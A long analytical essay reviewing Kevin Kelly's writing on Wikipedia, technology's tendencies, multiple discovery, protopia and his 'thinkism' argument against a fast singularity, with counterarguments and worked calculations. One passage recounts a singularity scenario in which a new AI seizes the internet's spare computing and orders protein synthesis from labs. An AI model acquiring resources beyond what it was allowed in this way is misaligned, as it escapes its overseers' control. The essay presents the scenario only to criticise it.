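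Editors responded with stricter rules. Since August 2025, administrators of the English edition have been able to delete unreviewed AI articles without the usual week of discussion if the signs are obvious, such as references that don't exist or remarks meant for the chatbot's user. In March 2026, editors banned the use of language models to write or rewrite articles, with exceptions for light copy-editing and translation. If they enforce the ban hastily, they could repeat the mistake of 2007 and drive away honest newcomers whose prose merely sounds like a chatbot's.

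Volunteers have also restrained the foundation. In June 2025 it began testing AI summaries at the top of articles, but paused the test within days because so many editors objected.

### What came from the bottom

Nupedia, Wikipedia's forerunner, is the best evidence that openness mattered. It had the same founders and much the same aim, but experts had to approve each article in several stages. It completed only about two dozen articles in three years, while Wikipedia had around 20,000 by the end of its first year. Sanger later started Citizendium, which required real names and gave experts a guiding role. In 2008 Kelly saw Citizendium as a hint of where Wikipedia was heading, but it attracted few contributors and dwindled.

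Kelly also predicted that within 50 years, a significant share of Wikipedia's articles would have controlled edits and peer review. Three months later, the German edition began holding back newcomers' changes until an experienced editor had checked them. The English edition does this for only a small fraction of its pages.

He suspected that the method might not work for much besides encyclopedias, and so far he has mostly been right. Ren, Zhang and Kraut (2018), in *How Did They Build the Free Encyclopedia*, note that few similar projects have been nearly as successful. An encyclopedia divides neatly into short articles that strangers can improve separately, unlike a novel or a textbook.

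Volunteer editors wrote Wikipedia's articles, chose the topics and did most of the checking. The founders provided the open software, the commitment to neutrality and a licence that lets anyone copy the entire encyclopedia. The licence also limits the power of whoever runs the site, because editors who disagree can take the articles elsewhere. In 2002 many Spanish-speaking editors did so and started a rival, worried that Wikipedia might carry advertising.

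Kelly's vitamin comparison is right about how few people hold special powers, but it understates how much Wikipedia depends on rules. It also suggests that order has to come from above, but volunteers wrote most of those rules and many of the bots that enforce them.

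## What Technology Wants: technology's own tendencies

In *What Technology Wants*, Kelly (2010) argues that technology as a whole behaves like a single system with tendencies of its own. He says that most inventions arrive roughly when they are due, whoever makes them, and that people can choose the form a technology takes but rarely whether it arrives.

Kelly started with the more practical problem of deciding which new inventions to let into his own life. He ran a popular website that reviewed tools, yet he had no smartphone or laptop.

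### The technium

Kelly calls the whole system of technology the "technium". It includes machines and software, but also laws, art, institutions and philosophical ideas, because he counts any useful product of a mind as technology, from *Hamlet* to the code for a web page. He considered the word "culture" but thought it missed the way inventions lead to more inventions. Nobody can make hammer handles without saws, for example, or pound saw blades without hammers.

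The historian David Nye, reviewing the book for American Scientist (2011), objects that its concept of technology includes too much to define anything. The critic Evgeny Morozov points out a practical difficulty in *A Severe Maverick Complex*, published in The New Republic the same year. If law and education count as technology, technology gets credit for the decline of slavery. But a word that covers both laptops and teachers doesn't help a poor country decide which to spend money on. Morozov accuses Kelly of using the broad definition to praise technology and the ordinary one, meaning gadgets, when he gives advice.

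### What "wants" means

In a talk at the Carnegie Council on the day the book came out, Kelly said the technium wants things as a plant wants light. The plant leans towards the light without knowing anything about it, and Kelly does not think the technium is conscious either. A want in this sense is a system's tendency to move in a certain direction. Morozov grants that this is less odd than it sounds, since people already accept that a market may "want" something that nobody trading in it wants.

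Kelly goes further and says that the technium has a little autonomy, which is growing. He counts self-repair, self-defence, self-maintenance, control over goals and self-improvement as signs of autonomy, but admits that no technology has them all. For example, communication networks can repair themselves but don't reproduce, and computer viruses reproduce but don't improve themselves.

Some of Kelly's evidence is thin. He reports that researchers can't explain a few per cent of the errors in internet traffic, and concludes that "the technium is whispering to itself", but an unknown cause doesn't make an error a message. He also describes PR2, a robot that searched its building for a power socket when its batteries ran low. One PR2 kept plugging itself in even when its batteries were full. Programmers had told the robot to look for power, so its behaviour shows that a machine can pursue an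 assigned goal in unplanned ways, but not that it can acquire a goal of its own.

Nye lists thirteen things Kelly thinks technology tends to increase: efficiency, opportunity, emergence, complexity, diversity, specialisation, ubiquity, freedom, mutualism, beauty, sentience, structure and evolvability. Mutualism here means that technologies increasingly depend on one another, and evolvability means that they get better at changing. Specialisation is the easiest to see. The first hammer did every job, and particular trades now have their own hammers.

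Nye finds the list arbitrary and asks whether its items conflict, such as whether more structure and specialisation bring more freedom. Kelly has also changed his mind about complexity. In the book, he bet that most technology would stay simple because simple things work. When Cooperman (2023) asked him about the bet in *The Technium, and how Kevin Kelly Changed His Mind*, he replied that the world was moving towards a different outcome, in which no one person can understand the most complex things people use each day.

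### A seventh kingdom of life?

Kelly expects these trends to continue because he thinks they began long before humans existed. The biologists John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry listed eight major transitions in how life organises information, from single replicating molecules to societies with language. Kelly continues the sequence from language to writing, printing, the scientific method, mass production and global communication. He calls the technium the "seventh kingdom" of life, after the six into which biologists had sorted living things.

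Kelly acknowledges that technology evolves differently from living things. The palaeontologist Niles Eldredge compared 17 features of his 500 cornets, which are brass instruments, and found that makers often borrowed from much older or unrelated designs, whereas animals inherit mainly from their parents. Technologies also rarely die out. Kelly picked a page of farm tools from an 1894–95 mail-order catalogue and found newly made versions of every item for sale online.

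These differences seem to deserve more weight than Kelly gives them. A corncob sheller does not reproduce; somebody has to want another one and make it. "Seventh kingdom" therefore works as a comparison but not as a classification.

At the Carnegie Council, Kelly traced the sequence back to the Big Bang, saying that the energy flowing through each gram of matter rises from stars to plants, animals and computer chips. He is right that living things release more power per kilogram than the Sun, which gives off about 0.0002 watts per kilogram, compared with more than 1 for a resting person. But a burning candle gives off more than 1,000 watts per kilogram, so this measure does not track complexity.

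### Several inventors at once

The better part of Kelly's case is historical. (Roughly) Daily recounts that Alexander Graham Bell reached the patent office only hours before Elisha Gray, who was also developing a telephone. In 1922 the sociologists William Ogburn and Dorothy Thomas published a list of 148 inventions and discoveries that several people had made independently at about the same time. AcaWiki's *Are Inventions Inevitable?* summarises their conclusion that an invention is inevitable once its preconditions are in place and does not depend on any one inventor. The sociologist Robert Merton studied 264 such "multiples" in 1961, and the psychologist Dean Simonton later combined several lists into one of 1,546 cases.

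It is tempting to think that so many coincidences must mean the inventions were bound to happen, but a simple model shows why they needn't. Suppose many people work independently, each with a small chance of making a given discovery, so that on average μ of them succeed. The probability that exactly *k* succeed is then:

μᵏ e^(−μ) / *k*!

If possible discoveries have an average of one discoverer each, 37 per cent have none, 37 per cent have one, and the remaining 26 per cent have two or more. The historian Derek de Solla Price noticed in 1963 that the multiple discoveries Merton studied fitted this pattern quite well.

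| People who make the discovery | Share of possible discoveries | Expected among 264 multiples | Merton's count |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 36.8% | – | – |
| One | 36.8% | – | – |
| Two | 18.4% | 184 | 179 |
| Three | 6.1% | 61 | 51 |
| Four | 1.5% | 15 | 17 |
| Five or more | 0.4% | 4 | 17 |

Multiples can therefore be common even when people miss more than a third of possible discoveries. For any one discovery to be 99 per cent certain, the average number of discoverers would have to be about 4.6, since e^(−4.6) ≈ 0.01. Only about 11 per cent of multiples would then involve just two people, compared with 68 per cent in Merton's list.

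The counts are probably too low, so this doesn't refute Kelly. He quotes Merton's view that every discovery with one known maker is a multiple that someone cut short by announcing it, and cites the mathematician Jacques Hadamard, who dropped a set of questions after seeing others begin on them. In a 1974 survey of 1,718 American scientists, 62 per cent said that someone had beaten them to a result at least once. Nobody knows how many rivals gave up, so we can't tell from the lists whether the true average number of makers per discovery is nearer one or five. The excess of discoveries with five or more makers also suggests that some were much riper than others.

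Multiples show that no single inventor was indispensable to those inventions. They also suggest that a missed discovery is more likely to be delayed than never made. If the same number of people tried again for as long, the share of discoveries nobody had made would fall from 37 to about 14 per cent (0.37²). But that assumes people keep trying, and a society can stop paying them.

Kelly also infers from Simonton's data that it is "essentially random" which scientist makes which discovery, but the model doesn't require this. The pattern would look almost the same if some scientists had much better chances than others, as long as each had only a small chance of making any particular discovery. The physicist Lord Kelvin took part in 30 multiples, which suggests that more than luck was involved.

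His best example is the four-factor formula, which physicists used to calculate whether a nuclear chain reaction would sustain itself. Six teams in France, Germany, the Soviet Union and the United States found it separately around the time of the Second World War, most of them working in secret. But they had learned the same physics and read the same early papers on fission, so they were less independent than the model assumes.

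### Does technology follow a fixed order?

A better test is to compare continents that had little contact with one another. Kelly and a statistician took 53 prehistoric innovations that the archaeologist John Troeng had traced to separate origins in three regions, and compared the order in which they appeared in each region. The orders agreed closely, with a correlation of 0.93, where 1 is a perfect match. Adding the Americas, which had 22 of the innovations, lowered the correlation to 0.85.

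Some of this agreement is unavoidable, because nobody can make an axe before learning to make a blade. Kelly says other regularities, such as metalwork always following pottery, have no obvious cause. In fact, people around the Great Lakes of North America hammered natural copper into tools thousands of years before they made pots. Smelting metal from ore did generally come after pottery, but the cause is fairly clear, since potters had learned to build very hot fires.

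Nye asks why the Maya, Aztecs and Incas never developed the wheel if the sequence is inevitable. Craftsmen in ancient Mexico did put wheels on small clay animals, but nobody had oxen or horses to pull a cart. This supports the modest version of Kelly's claim, that an invention spreads when the things it depends on are in place. It fits poorly with the stronger version, that every society follows the same path.

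Kelly's other evidence is Moore's law, the observation that the number of components on a computer chip doubles about every two years. Gordon Moore thought it had become a self-fulfilling prophecy, because every chip company invested enough to keep up with it. Kelly replies that similar curves began before anyone had noticed them. For example, the cost of reading DNA was falling exponentially while reviewers still doubted it. This is a good answer to Moore, but it doesn't show that the curves are beyond human control, since people still had to pay for each improvement. The rate of improvement can also change. Kelly cites a rule that the cost of hard-disk storage falls by 40 per cent a year, but since about 2011 it has fallen much more slowly.

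Early Indications' *Review Essay* (2010) calls Kelly's core hypothesis untestable, yet also says it has plenty of counterexamples. Both complaints are fair if they apply to different claims. Archaeologists can check the order of inventions, but no observation could show that technology doesn't "want" more beauty.

### How Kelly's view of control had changed

In *Out of Control*, Kelly wrote that builders could choose between control and adaptability. By *What Technology Wants* (2010), he no longer thought people had that choice for technology as a whole. He says the human mind is only one influence on the technium, perhaps the weakest, and that people should treat the technium as they treat nature, sometimes yielding to it and sometimes redirecting it.

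Kelly also seems to have changed his mind about prediction. In 1994 he called it a "universal law" that nobody could foresee what would emerge from a complex system without playing it out. Later he described the large-scale outlines of technology's course as "predetermined". In *The Technium*, an interview for Edge, Kelly (2014) reconciles the two ideas by comparing technology to a body. Every embryo goes through the same stages, but mutations are unpredictable. He thinks pottery would likewise come before electronics on a million inhabited planets, though the details would differ.

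The two ideas are consistent, but Kelly's comparison with an embryo assumes what he needs to prove. Biologists know the stages an embryo goes through because they have observed many embryos, whereas we have observed technology develop on only one planet.

### Choosing the form

Kelly says that 23 people invented incandescent light bulbs before Thomas Edison, using different filaments, voltages and bases. He concludes that the electric bulb was inevitable but Edison's version was not. Danny Hillis, who had evolved sorting networks, told him that perhaps 10,000 people think of a possibility, 1,000 see how it might work, 100 settle the details, ten build something reliable, and one gets the world to adopt it.

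Whether an invention was inevitable then depends on how vaguely one describes it. Kelly even thinks that stories about boy wizards with pet owls, magical schools and enchanted railway platforms were inevitable by the 1990s, though only J. K. Rowling could have written Harry Potter. This claim is hard to test, because nobody would have noticed if such stories had never been written.

The distinction also leaves more to human choice than "inevitable" suggests. The form of a technology can include who owns it, what it costs and what the law allows people to do with it. This may not matter much for light bulbs, but it mattered enormously for nuclear physics, as Kelly acknowledges, because six teams found the formula and only one country had the bomb in 1945.

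### What the Amish do with new tools

Kelly's model for choosing well is the Amish, Christian communities in North America who are known for driving horse-drawn buggies. He found them slow to adopt technology, but not opposed to it. Many run their workshop tools on compressed air from a diesel engine, and many who won't own a car will ride in someone else's. A trial typically goes like this:

1. Someone who is keen on a new tool asks the local bishop for permission to try it.
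2. The bishop agrees, on condition that the person will give it up if the community objects.
3. The neighbours watch, sometimes for years, to see what the tool does to family life and to their ties with one another.
4. The community keeps the tool, restricts it or rejects it.

Kelly admires the Amish for judging by experience and for having a shared standard, but he thinks humanity as a whole can't follow them. A review also titled *What Technology Wants* explains that the Amish can wait 50 to 100 years because other people find out how an invention works in the meantime.

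For everyone else he recommends the "proactionary principle", which the philosopher Max More had proposed as an alternative to precaution. People should try a new idea immediately, keep assessing it, rank its risks and correct any harm quickly. In 2014 he said that people can steer a technology only by using it, and that "prohibitions are always just postponements".

Some prohibitions have worked much better. Under the Montreal Protocol of 1987, governments phased out the refrigerator and spray-can chemicals that were destroying the ozone layer, and the layer is recovering. Kelly could reply that manufacturers switched to substitutes, so the ban redirected a technology without stopping it. Leaded petrol is harder for him to explain. Doctors warned about it in the 1920s, and drivers then tested it in use for decades while it damaged children's brains. The problem was corrected only when governments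 banned it.

The Amish trial works partly because the bishop can end it. If nobody can end a trial, it is hard to distinguish from adoption.

### Kaczynski's diagnosis

Kelly devotes a chapter to Theodore Kaczynski, the former mathematics professor known as the Unabomber, who killed three people and injured 23 with home-made bombs between 1978 and 1995. Kaczynski argued in his manifesto that technology takes away freedom and that people can't reform it piece by piece because it is one system. He thought a new device starts as an option and becomes a necessity. Cars, for example, changed cities so much that many people could no longer walk to work.

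Nye quotes Kelly as saying that the Unabomber, Ted Kaczynski, is right to call technology "a holistic, self-perpetuating machine", but Kelly rejects Kaczynski's conclusion that people must destroy the machine to be free. In his view, technology gives people more choices than it takes away, which is why so many leave villages for cities and so few go back. He thinks civilisation is better than Kaczynski's shack in almost every way.

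Migration is decent evidence that many people prefer cities, but it doesn't fully answer Kaczynski's point about necessity, because some villagers leave only after the school and shop have closed. Nye also finds it strange to expect more choices if, as Kelly believes, technology's power to change people is overtaking people's power to change it.

Morozov ridicules Kelly for treating Kaczynski, a murderer, as technology's sharpest critic. The French philosopher Jacques Ellul, whom Kaczynski had read, had described technology as an autonomous system decades earlier. Ellul would have been a harder opponent, because he accepted that technology made life longer and more comfortable and asked what people were giving up in return.

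### Protopia

Critics often called Kelly a utopian, and according to Eklof (2024), he coined "protopia" in a May 2011 blog post to answer them. Protopia is a state that gets slightly better each year but is never free of problems. P2P Foundation's *Slouching towards Protopia* reproduces his original wording, in which protopia contains "as many new problems as new benefits". Gilman (2026) reports in *Immanentizing the Eschaton, Nerd Edition* that Kelly still calls himself a protopian and says paradise would bore him.

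Kelly argues that even if technology's problems match its benefits, the result is still an improvement, because each round of problems and solutions leaves people with a few more choices. In 2014 he gave the example of the first stone hammer, which created a choice between building with it and killing with it. He calls the extra choice "an unalloyed good" that makes the benefits outweigh the problems.

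But an extra choice can leave everyone worse off. Suppose two neighbouring countries each get a payoff of 3 if neither arms. If only one arms, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both arm, each gets 1. Each country does better by arming whatever the other does, so both arm and get 1 instead of 3.

In a later newsletter essay, Kelly puts the improvement at 1 or 2 per cent a year, too little to notice except in retrospect. Anything growing at 1 per cent a year would be 2.7 times as large after a century. He supports his estimate with real long-run gains in health, safety and literacy. But his description of the world as 51 per cent good and 49 per cent bad is a different claim, because a small surplus of good compounds only if what people have already built helps them build more.

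Kelly concedes that protopia fails if a catastrophe such as a nuclear war interrupts the compounding. This limits trying everything at once. If the annual risk of such a catastrophe were half a per cent, the chance of at least one in a century would be 39 per cent (1 − 0.995¹⁰⁰).

### Whose wants?

Kelly also makes a moral case for more technology. He said at the Carnegie Council that if Mozart had lived before the piano, the world would have lost his genius, and that there must be people today whose instrument doesn't exist yet. He concludes that people have an obligation to invent more and to spread what they already have, including clean water and education.

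Morozov replies that it matters whose options increase. Mobile payments in Kenya gave police officers a new option, taking bribes without handling cash, which made corruption harder to trace. He also cites a 2007 estimate that about 50,000 people under 18 were mining cobalt, which is used in phone batteries, in the Democratic Republic of Congo and Zambia. He asks whether technology wants this or certain businesses do. The New Atlantis responded to Kelly's title by quoting the historian Leo Marx, who warned that treating machines as the cause of social upheavals distracts people from the economic and political relations behind them. Even Boing Boing's *Kevin Kelly's WHAT TECHNOLOGY WANTS* (2010), a friendly review, says Kelly understated the power of monopolies to distort progress.

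Some of Morozov's other criticisms are weaker. To show that economics explains technology better than evolution does, he says the QWERTY keyboard beat a superior rival, Dvorak, a story Kelly had rightly doubted in 1998. He also suggested that Kelly wrote the book to win corporate speaking work. Kelly replied, in a response quoted in The Dish's *Ruined By A Cheap Shot* (2011), that he had given about 100 talks on it without a fee and had paid his own travel costs for most of them. This rebuts the suggestion about money but doesn't answer the question about power.

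In 2014 Kelly said that the internet "wants to monitor" and that nobody can really stop the tracking, so people should try to make it more symmetrical. In 2021 Apple began requiring iPhone apps to ask permission before tracking people across other companies' apps and websites. Many users refused, and Facebook's parent company expected to lose about $10 billion in revenue the following year. Tracking continues in other forms, but much of it had depended on a default setting that one company could change.

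## "Thinkism" and the case against a fast singularity

Kelly believes that technology's course is largely predetermined, but he doesn't expect it to lead to a singularity, a period in which machines smarter than people change the world too fast to foresee. He wrote three essays against the idea on his blog, The Technium, between 2006 and 2008. He was still making much the same case in September 2026, after several heads of AI companies had announced that the singularity was under way.

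### What Vinge and Kurzweil predicted

The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge popularised the term "singularity" in a 1993 essay. He argued that machines more intelligent than people would build machines more intelligent still, and that nobody could foresee the result. Kahn (2026), in *Welcome to the singularity*, quotes his description of it as "the point where our models must be discarded and a new reality rules". Vinge wrote that he would be surprised if it happened before 2005 or after 2030. He was less definite about how long it would take, and in his *Talk for Accelerating Change 2005* he distinguished a "soft takeoff", which lasts years and may have no agreed beginning or end, from a much faster "hard takeoff".

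The inventor Ray Kurzweil predicted in his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near* that the singularity would come in 2045. According to Scientific American's *In the Year 9595*, he expects that by then computer intelligence will exceed that of all humanity a billion times over and people will become immortal. In 2001 he had claimed that the 21st century would bring 20,000 years of progress at the year 2000's rate, or an average of 200 times that rate.

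### Why every year looks like the takeoff

Kelly's main point in *The Singularity Is Always Near* (2006) is that the singularity is a mirage that moves with the observer, because an exponential curve seems to take off at whatever point it is viewed from. If the power of computers doubles every two years, the line on an ordinary chart stays near the bottom for decades and then shoots up at the right-hand edge, because the power ten years ago was only 1/32 of the power now. But five doublings always make a factor of 32, so someone drawing the chart in any other year would see the same takeoff. On a chart extended by ten years, today's near-vertical stretch becomes part of the flat bottom.

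Kurzweil (2006), in *Response to ‘The Singularity Is Always Near’*, agreed that exponential growth is smooth and that the singularity is not a single moment. He said he had always had in mind the event horizon around a black hole, which outsiders can't easily see past, rather than a point of infinite growth. He gave the example of the Arpanet, the forerunner of the internet. When it grew from 10,000 to 20,000 connected computers in a year, only a few thousand scientists cared. Ten years later it went from 10 million to 20 million, and the same doubling had far greater consequences.

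Kelly shows that nobody can date a singularity by looking for the bend in a curve, but a forecaster can still name a level at which something important changes and estimate when we will reach it. Kurzweil did this with the computing power needed to simulate a human brain, which he put at no more than 10¹⁶ calculations per second. The fastest supercomputer passed that figure in 2011 without any great upheaval. This doesn't refute Kurzweil, who had treated software as a separate problem, but it suggests that the level he chose mattered less than it seemed to.

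Kelly's argument also assumes that the growth is exponential. CITP's *Why the Singularity is Not a Singularity*, from a technology policy centre at Princeton, explains that mathematicians use the word when a growth rate goes to infinity, which never happens in exponential growth. But if something takes 10 years to double, then 5, then 2.5 and so on, in principle it would double infinitely often within 20 years. Physical limits would stop this long before then, but a curve of this kind still takes off in a particular year, whatever year it is viewed from. Machines that speed up the design of their successors might produce such a curve for a while, but only measurement can settle whether they do.

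Kelly also criticizes a chart in Kurzweil's book that runs from the origin of life to the personal computer. On it, the gap between one milestone and the next is roughly proportional to how long ago the first one occurred. Kelly says that Benjamin Franklin could have drawn the same chart in 1800 and concluded that the singularity was happening then. But suppose each gap is a tenth of the time remaining until the year 2000. In 1800 the gap is 20 years, so with Kurzweil's milestones Franklin would have seen the gaps level off at about 20 years instead of shrinking to nothing. He could have produced Kurzweil's picture only by adding inventions from his own day that Kurzweil leaves out. People do tend to overrate recent events, so Kelly is right to distrust the chart, though not for the reason he gives.

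Kelly's last point, which he calls the most important, is that people going through a shift to a new level of organisation can't see it. He told Gilman in 2026 that language was a singularity, and that no caveman announced that talking was about to reorganise society.

This time people are announcing it. Kahn reports that the founders of the payments company Stripe told investors in August 2026 that the world had entered the singularity on 1 January. Elon Musk had said much the same in January, and Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed in July. Kelly can reply that people at any point on an exponential curve could have said the same. But then his claim is compatible with both the cavemen's silence and the executives' announcements, so it tells us little about 2026 in particular.

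A reader replying to Kelly objected that a phase transition has nothing to do with speed. When water warms by one degree a minute, the thermometer shows no sign that it is about to boil, yet its behaviour changes completely when it does. The objection should appeal to Kelly, who argued in *Out of Control* that a growing crowd at some point stops behaving like its members. He accepts that such a shift is coming and disputes only that we will notice it at the time.

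### Forecasts and lifespans

*The Maes-Garreau Point* (2007) is about the forecasters. Pattie Maes, an MIT researcher, noticed that some of her male colleagues hoped to copy their minds into computers and expected this to become possible just in time for them to benefit. For a talk in 1993, she compared their predicted dates with the years they would turn 70. Rodney Brooks, a colleague, recalled that the years matched for each of them. Maes did not write up the talk or keep the data.

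Kelly and a researcher therefore made their own collection of forecasts. He then proposed a law, named after Maes and the journalist Joel Garreau, that most favourable predictions about future technology fall within the forecaster's lifetime. The "Maes-Garreau point" is the last year in which a prediction can come true while the forecaster is alive. For a 45-year-old in 2007 who expected to live to 80, it was about 2041.

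Kelly's evidence for the law is thin. The law says that most forecasts fall within the forecaster's lifetime, but only half of them did. He also assumed that everybody would live to 100, so a 40-year-old's forecast fit the law if it named any date in the next 60 years. Kelly admits that he did not check predictions about other technologies.

AI Impacts' *The Maes-Garreau Law* reports a better test. If everyone expected human-level AI in the year they turned 80, a 30-year-old would predict a wait of 50 years and a 70-year-old a wait of 10, giving a correlation of −1 between age and waiting time. In a collection of forecasts, the correlation was −0.017, so age accounted for about 0.03 per cent of the variation. AI Impacts adds that the law might still hold for mind copying because, unlike human-level AI, it could directly save the forecaster's life.

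Wishful thinking is also a poor explanation for forecasts that everyone will die. Gilman introduces his conversation with Kelly by noting that Jacob Coxon, a researcher at the AI company Anthropic, had resigned that week. Coxon said the people building AI believe it could kill everybody by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, put the odds above 10 per cent.

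Kelly told Gilman that there is "something to" the phrase "rapture of the nerds", which likens the singularity to the moment when some Christians expect Christ to lift believers into heaven. He finds it silly that people predict either paradise or extinction with nothing in between, and he prefers his own idea of protopia, a future of small, uneven improvements. The religious parallel may explain why the singularity appeals to people, but it doesn't show that the idea is wrong.

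### Intelligence and work

Kelly's third essay, *Thinkism* (2008), has the most substance. He begins by conceding that he sees nothing that would prevent people from building a machine as smart as themselves, and probably a smarter one. He thinks this may well happen before 2045. He then imagines that it happens on Kurzweil's 97th birthday, 12 February 2045, and says that "not much" would follow the next day.

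Kelly is replying to a scenario that believers in the singularity published. In it, the new AI takes over the internet's spare computing power within hours, spends a few more hours working out how artificial proteins fold, and emails orders to laboratories. Two days later it has a set of proteins that assemble themselves into a device for building nanotechnology. Kelly says the scenario confuses intelligence with work. He calls the belief that intelligence alone can solve problems quickly "thinkism".

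Kelly argues that intelligence can't replace data. Nobody can discover how a cell ages by reading everything ever published about cells, because the literature doesn't contain the answer. Somebody has to run experiments, and experiments on living things take days, months or years. Physicists a thousand times smarter than today's would learn nothing new about particles without a collider. A simulation can run fast, but people must check it against the real process, which happens at its own speed. Kelly still hopes that AI will speed up discovery significantly, and he expects it to ask questions that no human would ask.

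In a later restatement, *The Thinkism Fallacy*, Kelly adds that science also needs imagination, intuition and perseverance, which people can supply. This weakens his case, because perseverance is an odd quality to reserve for humans when an AI agent can repeat an experiment all night without getting discouraged. His argument from time doesn't depend on AI lacking any mental quality.

### A ten-year drug programme

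Suppose a drug takes ten years to develop. Scientists spend four of them thinking, which here includes choosing a target in the body and designing a molecule, and six running trials. An AI that thinks a thousand times faster would cut the four years to about a day and a half, but the drug would still take six years to develop because of the trials.

Computer designers use the same sum, known as Amdahl's law, to work out how much a faster component speeds up a whole machine. If thinking takes up a share *p* of the time and becomes *s* times faster, then:

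overall speed-up = 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*)

With *p* = 0.4 and *s* = 1,000, this gives 1 / (0.6 + 0.0004), or about 1.67. Making the AI a million times faster hardly changes the result, because the six years of trials remain. To make the whole programme ten times faster without shortening the trials, thinking would have to take up at least 90 per cent of the original time.

### What a better thinker could change

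Michael Anissimov, a writer sympathetic to the singularity, answered Kelly at length in *Think Twice* (2013). He agrees that science needs experiments, but he thinks a superior intelligence could choose better ones, run them faster, run many at once and learn more from each. It might need only ten experiments where people would need a thousand. If each experiment took a week and depended on the one before, the superior intelligence would finish in ten weeks, while people would take about 19 years.

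He supports this with inventions that came surprisingly late. The ancient Greeks and Romans had everything they needed to make a hot-air balloon, but as far as anyone knows, nobody flew in one until 1783. Lenses are at least 2,700 years old, and people took most of that time to turn them into microscopes. A shortage of data can't have been the only cause of these delays.

The drug calculation changes a lot if the AI also chooses better drugs. Roughly one in ten drugs that enter human trials reaches the market. Suppose a team works on one drug at a time and each failure takes as long as a success, though many real failures end sooner. At that rate, the team needs about ten attempts on average to get one drug to market.

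| | Years per attempt | Average attempts per success | Average years per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Today | 10 | 10 | 100 |
| Thinking 1,000 times faster | 6 | 10 | 60 |
| Also one success in five | 6 | 5 | 30 |
| Also one success in two | 6 | 2 | 12 |

Thinking faster makes the team less than twice as productive, while raising its success rate from one in ten to one in two multiplies its output by five. Both gains come from intelligence, but Kelly leaves out the second because he treats the experiments as fixed and considers only how long they take.

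Companies can also run programmes in parallel. At a success rate of one in ten, 44 simultaneous programmes have a 99 per cent chance of producing at least one drug, since 0.9⁴⁴ ≈ 0.01. At a success rate of one in two, seven are enough. Either way, the first drug arrives after six years. Better choices and parallel work can produce more new drugs in a decade, but a patient waiting for a particular drug waits just as long.

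It is not yet clear whether AI picks better drugs. In 2024 Madura Jayatunga and colleagues looked at molecules that companies had discovered with the help of AI. Between 80 and 90 per cent got through Phase 1, which mainly tests safety. That is well above the usual rate. In Phase 2, where a drug first has to show that it works, only about 40 per cent succeeded, much the same as other drugs, though very few had got that far. If the drugs then passed later trials at the usual rate, these figures would roughly double a drug's overall chance of approval, to about the level in the third line of the table.

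Some of Anissimov's other evidence supports Kelly. He describes a robotic system that tests 1,536 compounds at once, but a compound tested in a plastic well is still far from being a drug that patients can take. He also estimates that innovation went three or four times faster during the Second World War than before it, which is impressive but not instant. The war's most famous research programme, the Manhattan Project, illustrates Kelly's distinction between intelligence and work, because it spent most of its money on factories to produce uranium and plutonium.

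### When a simulation can stand in for the world

A reader commenting on the repost of Kelly's *Thinkism* objected that economists and biologists increasingly run experiments on detailed computer models, which is a kind of thinking. If the model is good enough, the reader argued, Kelly's distinction between thought and work no longer holds.

Second Thoughts' *Lab vs. Life* compares AlphaZero with Waymo's self-driving cars. AlphaZero needed three hours of training to play chess better than any human in history, because it could learn by playing against itself in a complete simulation of the game. Waymo's cars have been in development for about 20 years. Each stage has to be tested painstakingly on real roads, because a computer can't simulate everything that happens at a road junction.

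Protein folding, which Kelly's opponents expected AI to solve in an afternoon, partly supports his argument and partly counts against it. In 2020 Google DeepMind's AlphaFold learned to predict the shapes of most proteins accurately, and within two years it had produced predictions for some 200 million of them. Measuring a single one in the laboratory can take months or years. Kelly had written that checking a model must keep pace with the real thing, but once AlphaFold had passed its tests, scientists could use its predictions without checking every protein first. But AlphaFold had learned from about 170,000 structures that laboratories had worked out over half a century. Solving protein folding was also supposed to lead to a self-assembling nanotechnology kit delivered by FedEx, and years later nobody has received one.

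Kelly's more recent essay *Without a theory of intelligence* allows for this kind of success. He writes that scientific progress comes from new tools, as when the microscope led to germ theory, and compares AI to a new cyclotron.

### Amodei and the returns to intelligence

Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, rejects the instant singularity in *Machines of Loving Grace* (2024) for much the same reasons as Kelly, although he has a commercial interest in high expectations of AI. He even uses the example of physicists who lack accelerator data. "Intelligence may be very powerful, but it isn't magic fairy dust," he writes. He argues that it is also limited by chaotic systems that nobody can predict far ahead, laws and habits that people are slow to change, and the laws of physics.

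He frames the question as economists do. Just as an air force that has run out of planes gains little by hiring more pilots, more intelligence helps a lot with some tasks and little with others, and he wants people to estimate how much. For biology, he guesses that millions of copies of an AI smarter than a Nobel Prize winner could achieve 50 to 100 years of progress in five to ten years. That is about ten times the normal speed, compared with Kurzweil's 200 times. He is very sceptical that they could achieve 100 years of progress in one year, because many experiments must build on earlier results.

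Amodei's estimate relies on major breakthroughs, which he thinks come about once a year and drive more than half of progress in biology. These breakthroughs often come years later than they could have. For example, biologists knew about the bacterial defence system CRISPR from the 1980s but took another 25 years to realise that it could edit genes. He thinks AI could make such discoveries at least ten times as often.

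But overall progress speeds up tenfold only if everything that follows a breakthrough speeds up too. If breakthroughs account for half of progress and the other half continues at the old pace, the overall rate is 0.5 × 10 + 0.5 = 5.5 times the old one. Benefits also take time to arrive. Researchers showed in 2012 that CRISPR could cut chosen stretches of DNA, and regulators approved the first treatment based on it in late 2023. With a similar delay, a discovery made in the first year of Amodei's decade would reach patients after the decade ended.

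He expects the delay to shrink to about a year per drug. Trials are slow, he argues, largely because most drugs barely work, so it takes a huge study to detect any benefit. The standard formula for trial size supports this argument. A trial needs about 16(σ/δ)² people in each group to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an improvement of size δ, where σ is the standard deviation of patients' results. A weak drug with δ = 0.2σ therefore needs about 400 people per group, while one that works four times as well needs about 25.

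But a trial that small would miss many side effects. If a side effect occurs in one patient in a hundred, there is a 78 per cent chance (0.99²⁵) that none of the 25 people taking the drug will have it. A smaller trial would also still have to wait for a slow disease to progress. Amodei points out that regulators approved Covid vaccines in nine months and thinks two months would have been enough. But Moderna had designed its vaccine within days of seeing the virus's genetic sequence, so nearly all of the nine months was spent making and testing it.

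Ageing, Kelly's favourite example, is the worst case. To test directly whether a drug lets 80-year-olds live to 150, researchers have to wait 70 years. Amodei hopes for a biological marker that would show much sooner whether a treatment is working. Researchers would still have to confirm that the marker predicts lifespan, which also takes time.

### Mathematics and medicine

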